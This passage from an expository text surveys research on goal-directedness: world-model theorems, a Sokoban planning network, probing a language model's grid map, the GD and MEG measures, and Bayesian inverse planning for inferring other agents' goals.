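The robot can't influence how many attempts succeed, so it should pick the more likely alternative. If r is 6, turning right gives it a 65 percent chance and turning left 35 percent. If r is 7, turning left is better, at 62 percent against 38. A perfect agent therefore switches from right to left when r reaches 7, and from this we can infer that the gripper works between about 65 and 74 percent of the time. With 100 attempts, the switch would narrow this range to about one percentage point. Repeating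 the procedure for every state and action gives the whole world model.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. The error in the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. The estimate improves as the agent fails less often or can handle deeper goals. An agent that only needs to get the next step right doesn't need a world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could extract one from its choices.

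They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and they were more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below 1/2, and to agents that can't observe the full state. Because the goals concern the true state, an agent that can't fully observe it could achieve a goal without knowing that it had. If the goals concerned observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had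 to be quick, because the proof allows it unlimited time.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a world model, but Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the agent uses this model to plan. In principle, a giant table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without planning, like Shah's lookup table for noughts and crosses.

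The theorem also doesn't cover the Sokoban network. Players can't undo some moves in Sokoban, so some states can't be reached from others. The network also has only one task and doesn't take a goal as input. The evidence that it contains part of a world model comes from its kernels and from the interventions.

### Whether the network has a general goal

Bush and colleagues suggest that the network's planning has an implicit goal of connecting boxes with targets. When they removed the player from the board, so that no box could move, the network still planned routes from boxes to targets. It also did so in levels with five or six boxes, although it had trained only on levels with four. Taufeeque and colleagues go further in their 2025 study and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning.

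There is strong evidence that the network plans internally, but weaker evidence that it has an internal goal. A user can give STRIPS or a contrastive agent a new goal without changing anything else. The Sokoban network receives the targets as part of the board, and its weights start routes at those squares. We can move the targets, but we can't instruct the network to line the boxes up against a wall or leave one target empty.

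"Get the boxes onto the targets" counts as the network's goal if a goal is a pattern that helps to predict behaviour, because it predicts what the network plans even in unfamiliar levels. A stricter definition requires an internal representation of the desired outcome. To show that the network has one, researchers would still have to find something in it that represents "every box on a target", separately from its map of where the targets are, and show that changing it changes the plans. It may be easier to separate a goal from the current situation in a language model, because the model can receive its goal in words. Researchers have also tried to decode plans from language models.

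## A language model given its goal in words: the grid-world study

The Sokoban network had to learn its task from rewards, but a user can give a language model its task in one sentence. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave such an instruction to GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download and inspect. They looked for signs of the goal in the model's moves and internal activity.

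### Getting from A to G

The model navigates a maze drawn in text, in which A marks the agent and G the goal. The prompt asks it to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. The model sees the whole grid, reasons in writing and picks one move (up, down, left or right). It then receives the updated grid.

The grids had 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side and six densities of walls, from an open floor to a maze without loops. The model made ten attempts at each of ten grids for every combination of size and density, a total of 3,000 runs. The team used A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the shortest routes and compared every move with them. Every move was optimal on open floors, but only 66.6 percent were in the densest mazes. The model also did worse on larger grids.

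This decline is hard to interpret, because a model that can't work out the route and a model that doesn't try very hard would both do worse on difficult grids. The team therefore also changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, flipping them along the diagonal, or swapping A and G. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance, which suggests that the model was following the instruction rather than a habit, such as heading for the bottom right corner. However, these tests could have missed a habit. If the positions of A and G vary from grid to grid, a tendency to walk right helps on some grids and hurts on others, both before and after a reflection, so the average may not change.

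Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding each square until the agent had come within three squares of it. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, then both backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. Both models reasoned mostly about the next step and rarely about their past moves. The team dropped this version, so their results apply only to a goal that the model can always see.

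### The useless key

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to G and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The team then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached G 98.9 percent of the time, but it picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

A third set had two equally short routes to G, one of which passed over a key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs, while an agent indifferent to the key would have done so in about half. It reached G in 71.4 percent of runs, compared with 75.5 percent on the same grids without a key. With only about 100 runs of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance.

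Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in computer games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work even when the grid had no door. It also stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening the door, so a careless reader might fetch the key to be safe.

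### A coarse map inside the model

To find out what the model represents, the team recorded its activity at the last three tokens (small units of text) of the prompt, before it started reasoning. They trained a probe to tell from this activity and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Applying the probe to every square produces a map.

A non-linear probe (a small neural network) got the best result, labelling 75.7 percent of squares correctly on the 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted inputs, got 39.1 percent. The non-linear probe recognised the goal's square 83 to 99 percent of the time, depending on grid size, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its single best guess for the position of A or G was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. It recovered the walls less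 clearly. Some of the non-linear probe's accuracy may come from its own processing.

The team then asked whether the model's mistakes would be correct moves on this map. For example, if the model places G two squares too far left, a step left may be wrong on the real grid but right on the map.

| Squares per side | Moves optimal on the real grid (%) | Moves optimal on the decoded map (%) | Mistaken moves that were optimal on the decoded map (%) |
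|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

The last column averages 57.9 percent. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from the model's imprecise picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because usually one or two of the four moves are optimal. Even a map unrelated to the model would make about a quarter to a half of its mistakes look optimal. In the densest mazes, the figure in the last column was only 37.4 percent.

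In the table, the decoded map explains the model's moves slightly or clearly worse than the real grid does at every size. It should explain them better if it shows what the model believes. Most of the moves that looked wrong on the map were right on the real grid. This may be because the model can look back at the grid in the prompt while it reasons, whereas the probe only reads its activity from before the reasoning starts. The team got a better fit by allowing up to ten candidate positions each for A and G, but that also makes more moves count as optimal.

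### Reading the next few moves

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to read the model's next ten moves from the same kind of activity. The decoder output all ten at once so that it couldn't use the earlier moves to predict the later ones.

The decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 percent afterward, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Before the model reasoned, the decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent by chance. Chance is a low standard here, because an agent that has just moved right in a corridor will probably move right again, and a decoder that had learned only this would also beat chance.

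Activity after reasoning predicted sequences of up to four moves better than activity before reasoning did, but the reverse was true for longer sequences. The map's accuracy also fell from about 75 to 60 percent during reasoning. The model's activity at these tokens thus seems to shift from encoding the layout of the grid to encoding its next move.

### Changing the model's activity

In the Sokoban network, altering the plan at a few squares could send the player along a different route. The equivalent intervention on the language model mostly failed to change its move. The team made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of A or G and shared no optimal first move. They copied activity from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other and checked whether the model switched moves. When they copied activity in only a single layer, the model did not switch in any of 456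 attempts.

Copying the activity in all layers at once did change the move, but only when done at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. This is weak evidence about the map, because replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is almost the same as showing it the other grid, and replacing everything just before the answer is almost the same as replacing the answer. The probes show that information about A and G is present, but nobody has shown that the decoded map guides the moves.

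Some of the same researchers looked for the causal link elsewhere. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B on a fixed 9-by-9 grid with a key and a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move immediately. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 35 percent in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92 percent in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the model explicitly stated its choice, its preference had nearly always settled before then, typically 523 tokens earlier.

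Okcu and colleagues then gave the model reasoning text from a different decision, and its forced choice followed that text. Editing its internal activity during reasoning had much less effect. The best causal evidence for this model therefore concerns its written reasoning about the goal.

They also found that the model's moves can conflict with information it has reported correctly. In three examples, it reported that a wall blocked the way and then moved into the wall. To measure this more generally, they used the model's choices to estimate a value for each state, then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given the model's apparent beliefs. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.467 to 0.268, although the probes located the agent less accurately afterwards. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the estimated values predicted only 29.2 percent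 of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after.

### Signs of goals in other models

Evidence about stronger models is less direct. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examines 946 plans written by models playing Risk, a board game about conquering territories. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5 percent of its plans, Claude in 3.1 percent, Kimi in 1.4 percent and GPT-5.1 in 0.4 percent. Gemini mentioned it more often as it got closer to winning, and in every plan once it held 20 or more territories.

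Players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns with such a mention and 4.1 on other turns. But most of the mentions came from Gemini, so the difference may only reflect how Gemini plays. A player can also pursue an objective without restating it every turn.

OpenVLA-OFT is a robot model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) identifies directions in its internal activity that change how far a mug is from its target plate, or how far the robot's hand is from the mug. Adding activity along such a direction makes the robot move towards the goal. This activity feeds straight into the component that outputs movements, so a change there is unlikely to be lost. The steering result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the 456 failures in the grid world. It is better evidence that the robot's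 actions are easy to steer than that the robot has a stored goal.

### Measuring whether a model uses its abilities

Performance alone can't separate an agent that is unable to reach its goal from one that isn't really trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance with what its own capabilities allow:

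GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average score, R₀ is the score of an agent that acts at random, and R* is the best score possible with the model's capabilities. A GD of 1 means the model uses its capabilities fully, and a GD of 0 means it does no better than chance. For example, if random choices produce a 15 cm tower, the model's capabilities allow an 18 cm tower, and the model builds a 17 cm tower, then GD is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

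To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues test the skills a task requires one at a time. In one task, the model has three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high, and must build the tallest possible tower out of two. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 percent. In a separate test, it only has to estimate the height of one block. A simulation applies the errors from this test to the blocks in the tower task and picks the two that seem tallest. This gives the score the model would get if it measured as carefully in the tower task as in the single-block test.

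In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong and Wikipedia excerpts interrupted the work. A final task combined everything.

The team tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but most models fell short, especially when they had to measure. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. A single measurement of a 10 cm block is typically off by 1 cm, and averaging 16 measurements reduces the typical error to about 0.25 cm. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and started building anyway. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, which is higher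 than any block could be.

Longer prompts did not explain the decline. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its capabilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that GD measures a fairly general property of a model.

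The method assumes that a model makes a full effort in the short tests. If it doesn't, the method underestimates its capabilities and overestimates its GD. The score also measures only how the model pursues the goal in the prompt. A developer may have trained the model to keep its answers short, and taking one measurement per block serves that goal quite well. Finally, the results are old, and the team left out reasoning models because these kept inventing the environment's replies, so we can infer little from the scores about the models of late 2026.

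### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us to predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. They take a utility function, use it to predict the agent's actions, and measure how much better the predictions are than random guesses. For a single decision, the formula is

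MEG = max over β of E[ln P_β(a | s)] − ln(1/n)

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. P_β(a | s) is the probability that the softmax choice rule gives to the agent's action a in situation s. n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over what the agent actually does. Choosing the best β lets an imperfect agent count as pursuing the goal.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares and can see which one contains cheese. It goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time. With the best β, the softmax rule predicts the same 80 percent, and the average log probability of the mouse's actions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese, or always avoids it, scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, because its behaviour is fully predictable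 from where the cheese is.

MacDermott and colleagues tested agents in a small grid with a cliff. They enlarged the goal area step by step and, for each size, scored an agent that was optimal for that area. The agent's score for its own goal was lower when the area was larger, because the goal was easier and more ways of acting would have done well. The score stayed higher when they searched for the best-fitting utility function. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better.

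MEG handles Rohin Shah's objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function, by restricting what the utility function may depend on. If it may depend on the agent's own actions, every agent with a fixed rule gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs, because its outputs are its actions. The utility should instead depend on something the actions affect, such as the cheese. If researchers leave out the thing an agent cares about, its score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change when the agent meets new situations.

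The two measures can disagree. Suppose one mouse always tries to reach the cheese but stumbles the wrong way 20 percent of the time. Another mouse never stumbles but goes the wrong way just as often because it isn't very interested in the cheese. MEG is 0.19 for both, since they behave identically. With a score of 1 for cheese and 0 otherwise, GD is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1 for the clumsy mouse and (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 for the other. GD is closer to what we usually mean by trying, but only if we can find out separately how clumsy the mouse is. Arghal and colleagues judged the model's moves by its own blurred map for a similar purpose.

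### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Several of their examples modify the mouse's grid. In one, there is no cheese, so every route is equally good and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how we set up the formal model.

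MEG is zero whenever the agent can't affect the outcome, which seems right for the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in such a case, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. They think Everitt and colleagues' approach could in principle handle these examples because it takes capabilities into account. But as written, the formula for GD gives 0/0 here, because the actual, random and best possible scores are all the same.

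These cases are less damaging than they look. A score of zero means that this grid provides no evidence about what the mouse wants, which is how MacDermott and colleagues interpret it. We can test the mouse again in a grid with cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves describe these problems as technical and easy to address.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food? Would it still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow? Adding a condition to the list that describes a goal gives a slightly different goal, which may fit the same behaviour. The delivery robot's goal had the same problem when its owner specified it with a single observed state.

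Experiments can settle some of these questions. Replacing the cheese with bread would help show whether the mouse's goal is cheese or food in general, and removing the door in the grid world showed that the key attracted the model even when the key was useless. But there are always more conditions to test. We usually stop when the remaining differences no longer matter to us, so when we stop depends on our interests as well as on the mouse.

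Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise the search for goals inside a system. Different systems may store the same goal in different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse could be looking for cheese while only being aware of looking for something yellow. To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given the weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. This is a problem for anyone who wants one probe for all networks, but not for Arghal and colleagues, who trained their probes on the activity of a single model.

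Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching agents in realistic simulations instead of measuring their goals, partly because it is hard to measure one agent's goals when others are reacting to it. They accept that measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions. In response to this kind of worry, *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a formal measure already states its assumptions, because it gives a score relative to a specified candidate goal. This seems right. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument shows that goal-directedness is a relation between an agent, a description of a goal and a set of situations, but it doesn't follow that researchers can choose the result. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer.

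### Whether a goal is internal or attributed

This dispute stems from two rival views of a goal, as a pattern in behaviour and as an internal state. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply both to language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Interpretationism defines beliefs and desires by behaviour alone. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. Representationalism also requires internal states that represent the world and play the right role in causing the behaviour.

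Interpretationism can seem to make goals too easy to attribute. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that for any system that doesn't act randomly, some combination of goal and environment makes its behaviour the only optimal one. As in Shah's objection, the goal can amount to doing whatever the system does anyway. McGregor and colleagues accept that several attributions can fit the same system, because they regard attributing goals as an observer's choice. But they admit that their theory can't yet identify the more useful attributions, and Dennett's view depends on goals explaining some systems much better than others.

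Goldstein and Levinstein consider coding agents the most striking behavioural evidence. These language models break a large task into parts, write a plan, test their code and try something else when it fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants to meet the user's specification. But the user supplies the goal, many agents start each session without memory of the last, and the agent's behaviour results from several layers of training and instructions that may conflict.

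Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious threat to attributing goals to language models. A small change in wording can make a model behave quite differently, so it may not have one goal that it pursues by various means. They suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent, one with the goal of winning at chess and another with the goal of writing a poem, or that a stable goal such as pleasing the user might explain all the different behaviour.

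The second answer could explain almost any reply as an attempt to please someone, so it needs to predict which reply the model will give. The first answer fits the grid world fairly well, since the model mostly does what its prompt asks, although a useless key distracted it within a single task.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades this kind of stability. A system at level 0 only reacts, one at level 1 can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and one at level 2 keeps its goal within a single context. GPT-OSS-20B seems to fall between levels 1 and 2, although Arghal and colleagues did not try to redirect it.

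Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have stable dispositions to act. They expect the question to become easier for representationalists to answer, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that store a goal from those that only appear to have one.

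The grid-world study doesn't yet provide such a test, because every prompt asked the model to reach G. The probe finds where the model believes G is, but a model told to avoid G would need that belief too, so the results can't separate the model's goal from its beliefs about the grid. Researchers could show the model the same grid with different instructions, such as "reach G", "avoid G" and "stay where you are", and look for activity that changes with the instruction. They could then copy that activity from an "avoid G" run into a "reach G" run and see whether the model starts to avoid G.

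## Inverse planning: inferring another agent's goal from its actions

Arghal and colleagues knew the goal of the model in their grid world because they wrote it in the prompt. But an agent that shares a building with other agents usually has to work out their goals by watching them. In inverse planning, the observer assumes that the other agent plans fairly sensibly and looks for the goal that best explains its actions.

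### Bayes' rule for goals

The observer starts with a list of possible goals and applies Bayes' rule to each:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The prior, P(goal), is how probable the observer considered the goal before seeing the actions. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is how probable those actions would be if the agent had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for each goal and scales the products so that they add up to 1.

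Suppose a delivery robot watches a cleaning robot in a long corridor with a charger at end A and a store cupboard at end B. The delivery robot initially treats both destinations as equally likely. Each step the cleaner takes subtracts half a unit of value. A step in the wrong direction leaves it two steps further from its goal than a step in the right direction would, so the wrong step is worth one unit less. With β = 1, the softmax choice rule then gives the cleaner a 73 percent chance of stepping towards its goal and a 27 percent chance of stepping away.

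If the cleaner takes one step towards A, the probability that A is its goal rises from 50 to 73 percent. After two steps it is 0.73²/(0.73² + 0.27²), or 88 percent, and after three it is 95 percent. A step towards B would then lower it back to 88 percent.

The result also depends on the prior and on β. If the cleaner goes to the charger on only one trip in ten, three steps towards A raise the probability from 10 to 69 percent. With β = 3, one step is as informative as three steps with β = 1. With β = 0, the cleaner moves at random, so its steps give no information about its goal.

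### Plan recognition with an ordinary planner

In a corridor it is easy to see which step suits which goal. In block stacking, the observer first has to solve a planning problem for each goal. Early programs for plan recognition, as computer scientists call this task, relied on hand-written descriptions of how people typically carry out each task. In 2010, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed how to use an ordinary planner instead. For each candidate goal G, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference in cost gives the likelihood:

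Δ = cost(G without O) − cost(G with O)

P(O | G) = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ))

Take the three-block problem again, with C on A, and with A and B on the table. The observer sees the arm move C from A to the table and considers three goals equally likely. With β = 1, the results are:

| Goal | Moves with the observed action | Moves without it | Δ | Likelihood | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
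| A on B and B on C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.73 | 49% |
| A on C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 33% |
| C on B | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 18% |

An arm whose goal was C on B could have put C there directly, so this goal becomes less likely. The tower takes the most moves but is the most probable goal, because the method compares two ways of reaching the same goal and so doesn't penalise difficult goals.

The planner needs no changes. The programmer invents a fact that only the observed action makes true, such as "the arm has moved C from A to the table", and adds either this fact or its negation to the goal. The plan may contain other actions between the observed ones, so the method still works if the observer missed some actions. But the observer has to supply the list of candidate goals, and the method assumes the other agent knows the full state.

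### How people infer goals in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people's judgments follow Bayes' rule. They showed 16 people 99 short animations in which a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moved through a maze towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused before the alien arrived, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

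In some mazes, the shortest route to goal B went through a gap in a wall, so an alien that walked around the wall was probably not heading for B. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B in these cases, even when the alien's latest steps fit both goals equally well. When the wall had no gap, participants learned little from the detour, because the alien had no other way past. So people took into account the routes the alien could have taken but didn't.

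In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer part of each route and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal one or more times and then predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlations between the ratings and the predictions of four models, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

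| What the model assumes | Present goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alien has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The alien may make one stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The third experiment shows why the content of the goal matters. If an alien makes the same detour from several starting points, it probably wants to visit a place on the way, and participants expected it to make the detour again. A model in which goals can change explains each detour as a change of goal, so it can't predict the next one.

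No single model did best in all three experiments, and the team fitted the models to each experiment's ratings separately. The best model's β was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. The results therefore support inverse planning in general more than any particular account of what people assume. In the first experiment, using only the latest move worked nearly as well as the best model, because most of the animations had only one obvious interpretation. The instructions also told participants that the aliens were heading for goals, so the experiments didn't test how people decide whether something has a goal.

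### Inferring beliefs along with desires

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studied agents that, unlike the aliens in the maze, couldn't see everything. In its main scenario, a student leaves the office to buy lunch from a food truck. There are three trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot but walks past it to look at the far spot, which is behind a building. The student finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean truck.

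Participants concluded that the student liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck is the most likely goal even though it does not appear in the scene, because a student who liked Korean food best would not have walked past the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed at the second. A student who liked Mexican food best but was sure that the far spot was empty would not have gone to look.

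The team's model considers every combination of beliefs, desires, percepts (what the agent sees) and situations. For a single action, the probability of a combination is proportional to the product of four terms:

P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The first term is the softmax choice rule. The second updates the agent's belief based on what it sees, and the third lets it see whatever is in its line of sight. The last term is the prior. Together they cover observations, beliefs, goals and actions, as the delivery robot's model of the cleaner does.

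In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in scenarios of this kind. In the second, participants could not see the food carts and had to infer where they were. They knew that the agent preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. Suppose the agent sees the north cart, goes to look at the west cart, and returns north without checking the east. The Afghan cart must be in the west and closed, since otherwise the agent would have stayed there or gone on to look for it in the east. The agent settles for the north cart, so it is Burmese. Most participants worked this out. In the same way, if a cleaning robot drives up to a charger and leaves immediately, the delivery robot can infer without going there that the charger is dead.

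The table compares the full model's correlations with those of three simpler ones.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The agent always knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from the agent's movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out false beliefs also made the model worse at inferring desires, because without them it can't explain why someone would walk towards a truck that isn't there. A model based on movement cues predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model, but it had ten weights fitted to those ratings, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters. Baker and colleagues left out five of the 78 scenarios in the first experiment because the agent's behaviour in them wasn't rational, so the correlations don't show how people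 interpret irrational behaviour.

### Two recent systems

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, built an agent that watches a single demonstration, infers the goal and pursues it. The agent first practises alone with a version of the contrastive algorithm, choosing the states it has visited least as its goals. Because the goal of each practice trial is known, these trials can train a second network to infer a goal from a route.

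The network has to take into account how hard each goal is to reach. If the softmax rule applies to whole routes, then

P(g | route) ∝ P(g) × exp(R_g) / Z_g

where R_g is the reward the route would earn if g were the goal, and Z_g is the average of exp(R_g) over all the routes the agent could have taken. Suppose a robot passes through both the lobby and the store room, and visiting the goal earns a reward of 1. Nine out of ten random routes pass through the lobby, and one in ten passes through the store room. Z is then 2.55 for the lobby and 1.17 for the store room. If both were equally likely at first, the store room is now the goal with a probability of 68 percent. Without Z, the observer would still consider them equally likely.

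Wantlin and colleagues prove that a rival method, which infers rewards from the states a demonstrator visits but omits this correction, can imitate the wrong behaviour. In simulated tasks with a four-legged robot and robot arms, their agent consistently earned a larger share of the demonstrator's reward than the rival did, even when the rival trained on data from the demonstrator. However, the demonstrators in these tasks could stay at their goal after reaching it, and the agent already did well when it took the last state as the goal. This shortcut would fail if the goal were to throw a ball to a certain height. The demonstrators had also learned with a contrastive algorithm, so they probably behaved much as the observer would have. In a harder test, the demonstrators had learned to run, jump or flip from ordinary rewards. Wantlin and colleagues included speed and rotation in the goal, and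 their agent again imitated better than its rivals.

A language model can estimate the likelihoods instead. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had a person and a robot arm build a structure together from nine pieces. Each had a picture of how the structure should look from their own side and could not see the other's picture. For each of four possible pictures, GPT-5.4 nano predicted what a person with that picture would do, then compared the prediction with what the person had done. The comparison served as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The person and the robot could also talk, and a separate program rejected physically impossible moves.

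Five graduate students worked with three versions of the robot. They needed 5.2 steps on average with goal inference and 6.4 when the same language model did not infer their goal. Their average trust score was 68.6 beforehand, 84.9 after working with the version that inferred their goal and 81.1 after the version that did not. With only five participants, the differences between these two versions could be due to chance. The probability of the correct picture started at 25 percent and rose on average at both updates.

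The third version used a policy that had learned by playing with another learned policy. In simulation, two policies trained this way completed the task every time in five steps, but one paired with a language model never completed it. Four of the five students gave up on this robot in frustration, and trust fell to 57.1. The policy had probably learned to work with a partner that behaved like its training partner, and people behave differently.

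### Opposite goals behind the same actions

All these methods assume that agents are more likely to choose good actions than bad ones. In the corridor, this means β is positive. If β were −1, the cleaner would prefer the worse action, and after three steps towards A, the probability that its goal is B would be 95 percent.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. An observer who sees only the policy can always divide it up in several ways. For example, if the cleaner always drives to the charger when its battery is low, four possible explanations are:

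| What the cleaner's reward favours | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Being charged | It takes the best action |
| Not being charged | It takes the worst action |
| Doing exactly what it does | It takes the action with the most immediate reward |
| Nothing | It does what it does regardless of reward |

The third explanation uses the kind of utility function in Rohin Shah's objection. All four explanations predict the same actions in every situation. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planner.

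Choosing the simplest explanation may not identify the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. The first two explanations differ by little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish them. The last two may even be simpler than the truth, since an accurate account of a person has to include all their biases. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that such details make the true explanation long.

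They reply that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't provide. People often agree about what somebody else wants, so they must share some such assumptions. Assuming that β is positive rules out the cleaner that hates being charged. That assumption seems safe for a robot built to be useful, or for an animal whose ancestors survived.

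The softmax rule doesn't handle systematic mistakes, because it treats errors as random and so expects them to average out over time. Suppose the cleaner has a faulty wheel that pulls it towards A. Once it has taken ten more steps towards A than towards B, the observer will be over 99.99 percent certain that A is its goal, and further steps towards A will make the observer more confident.

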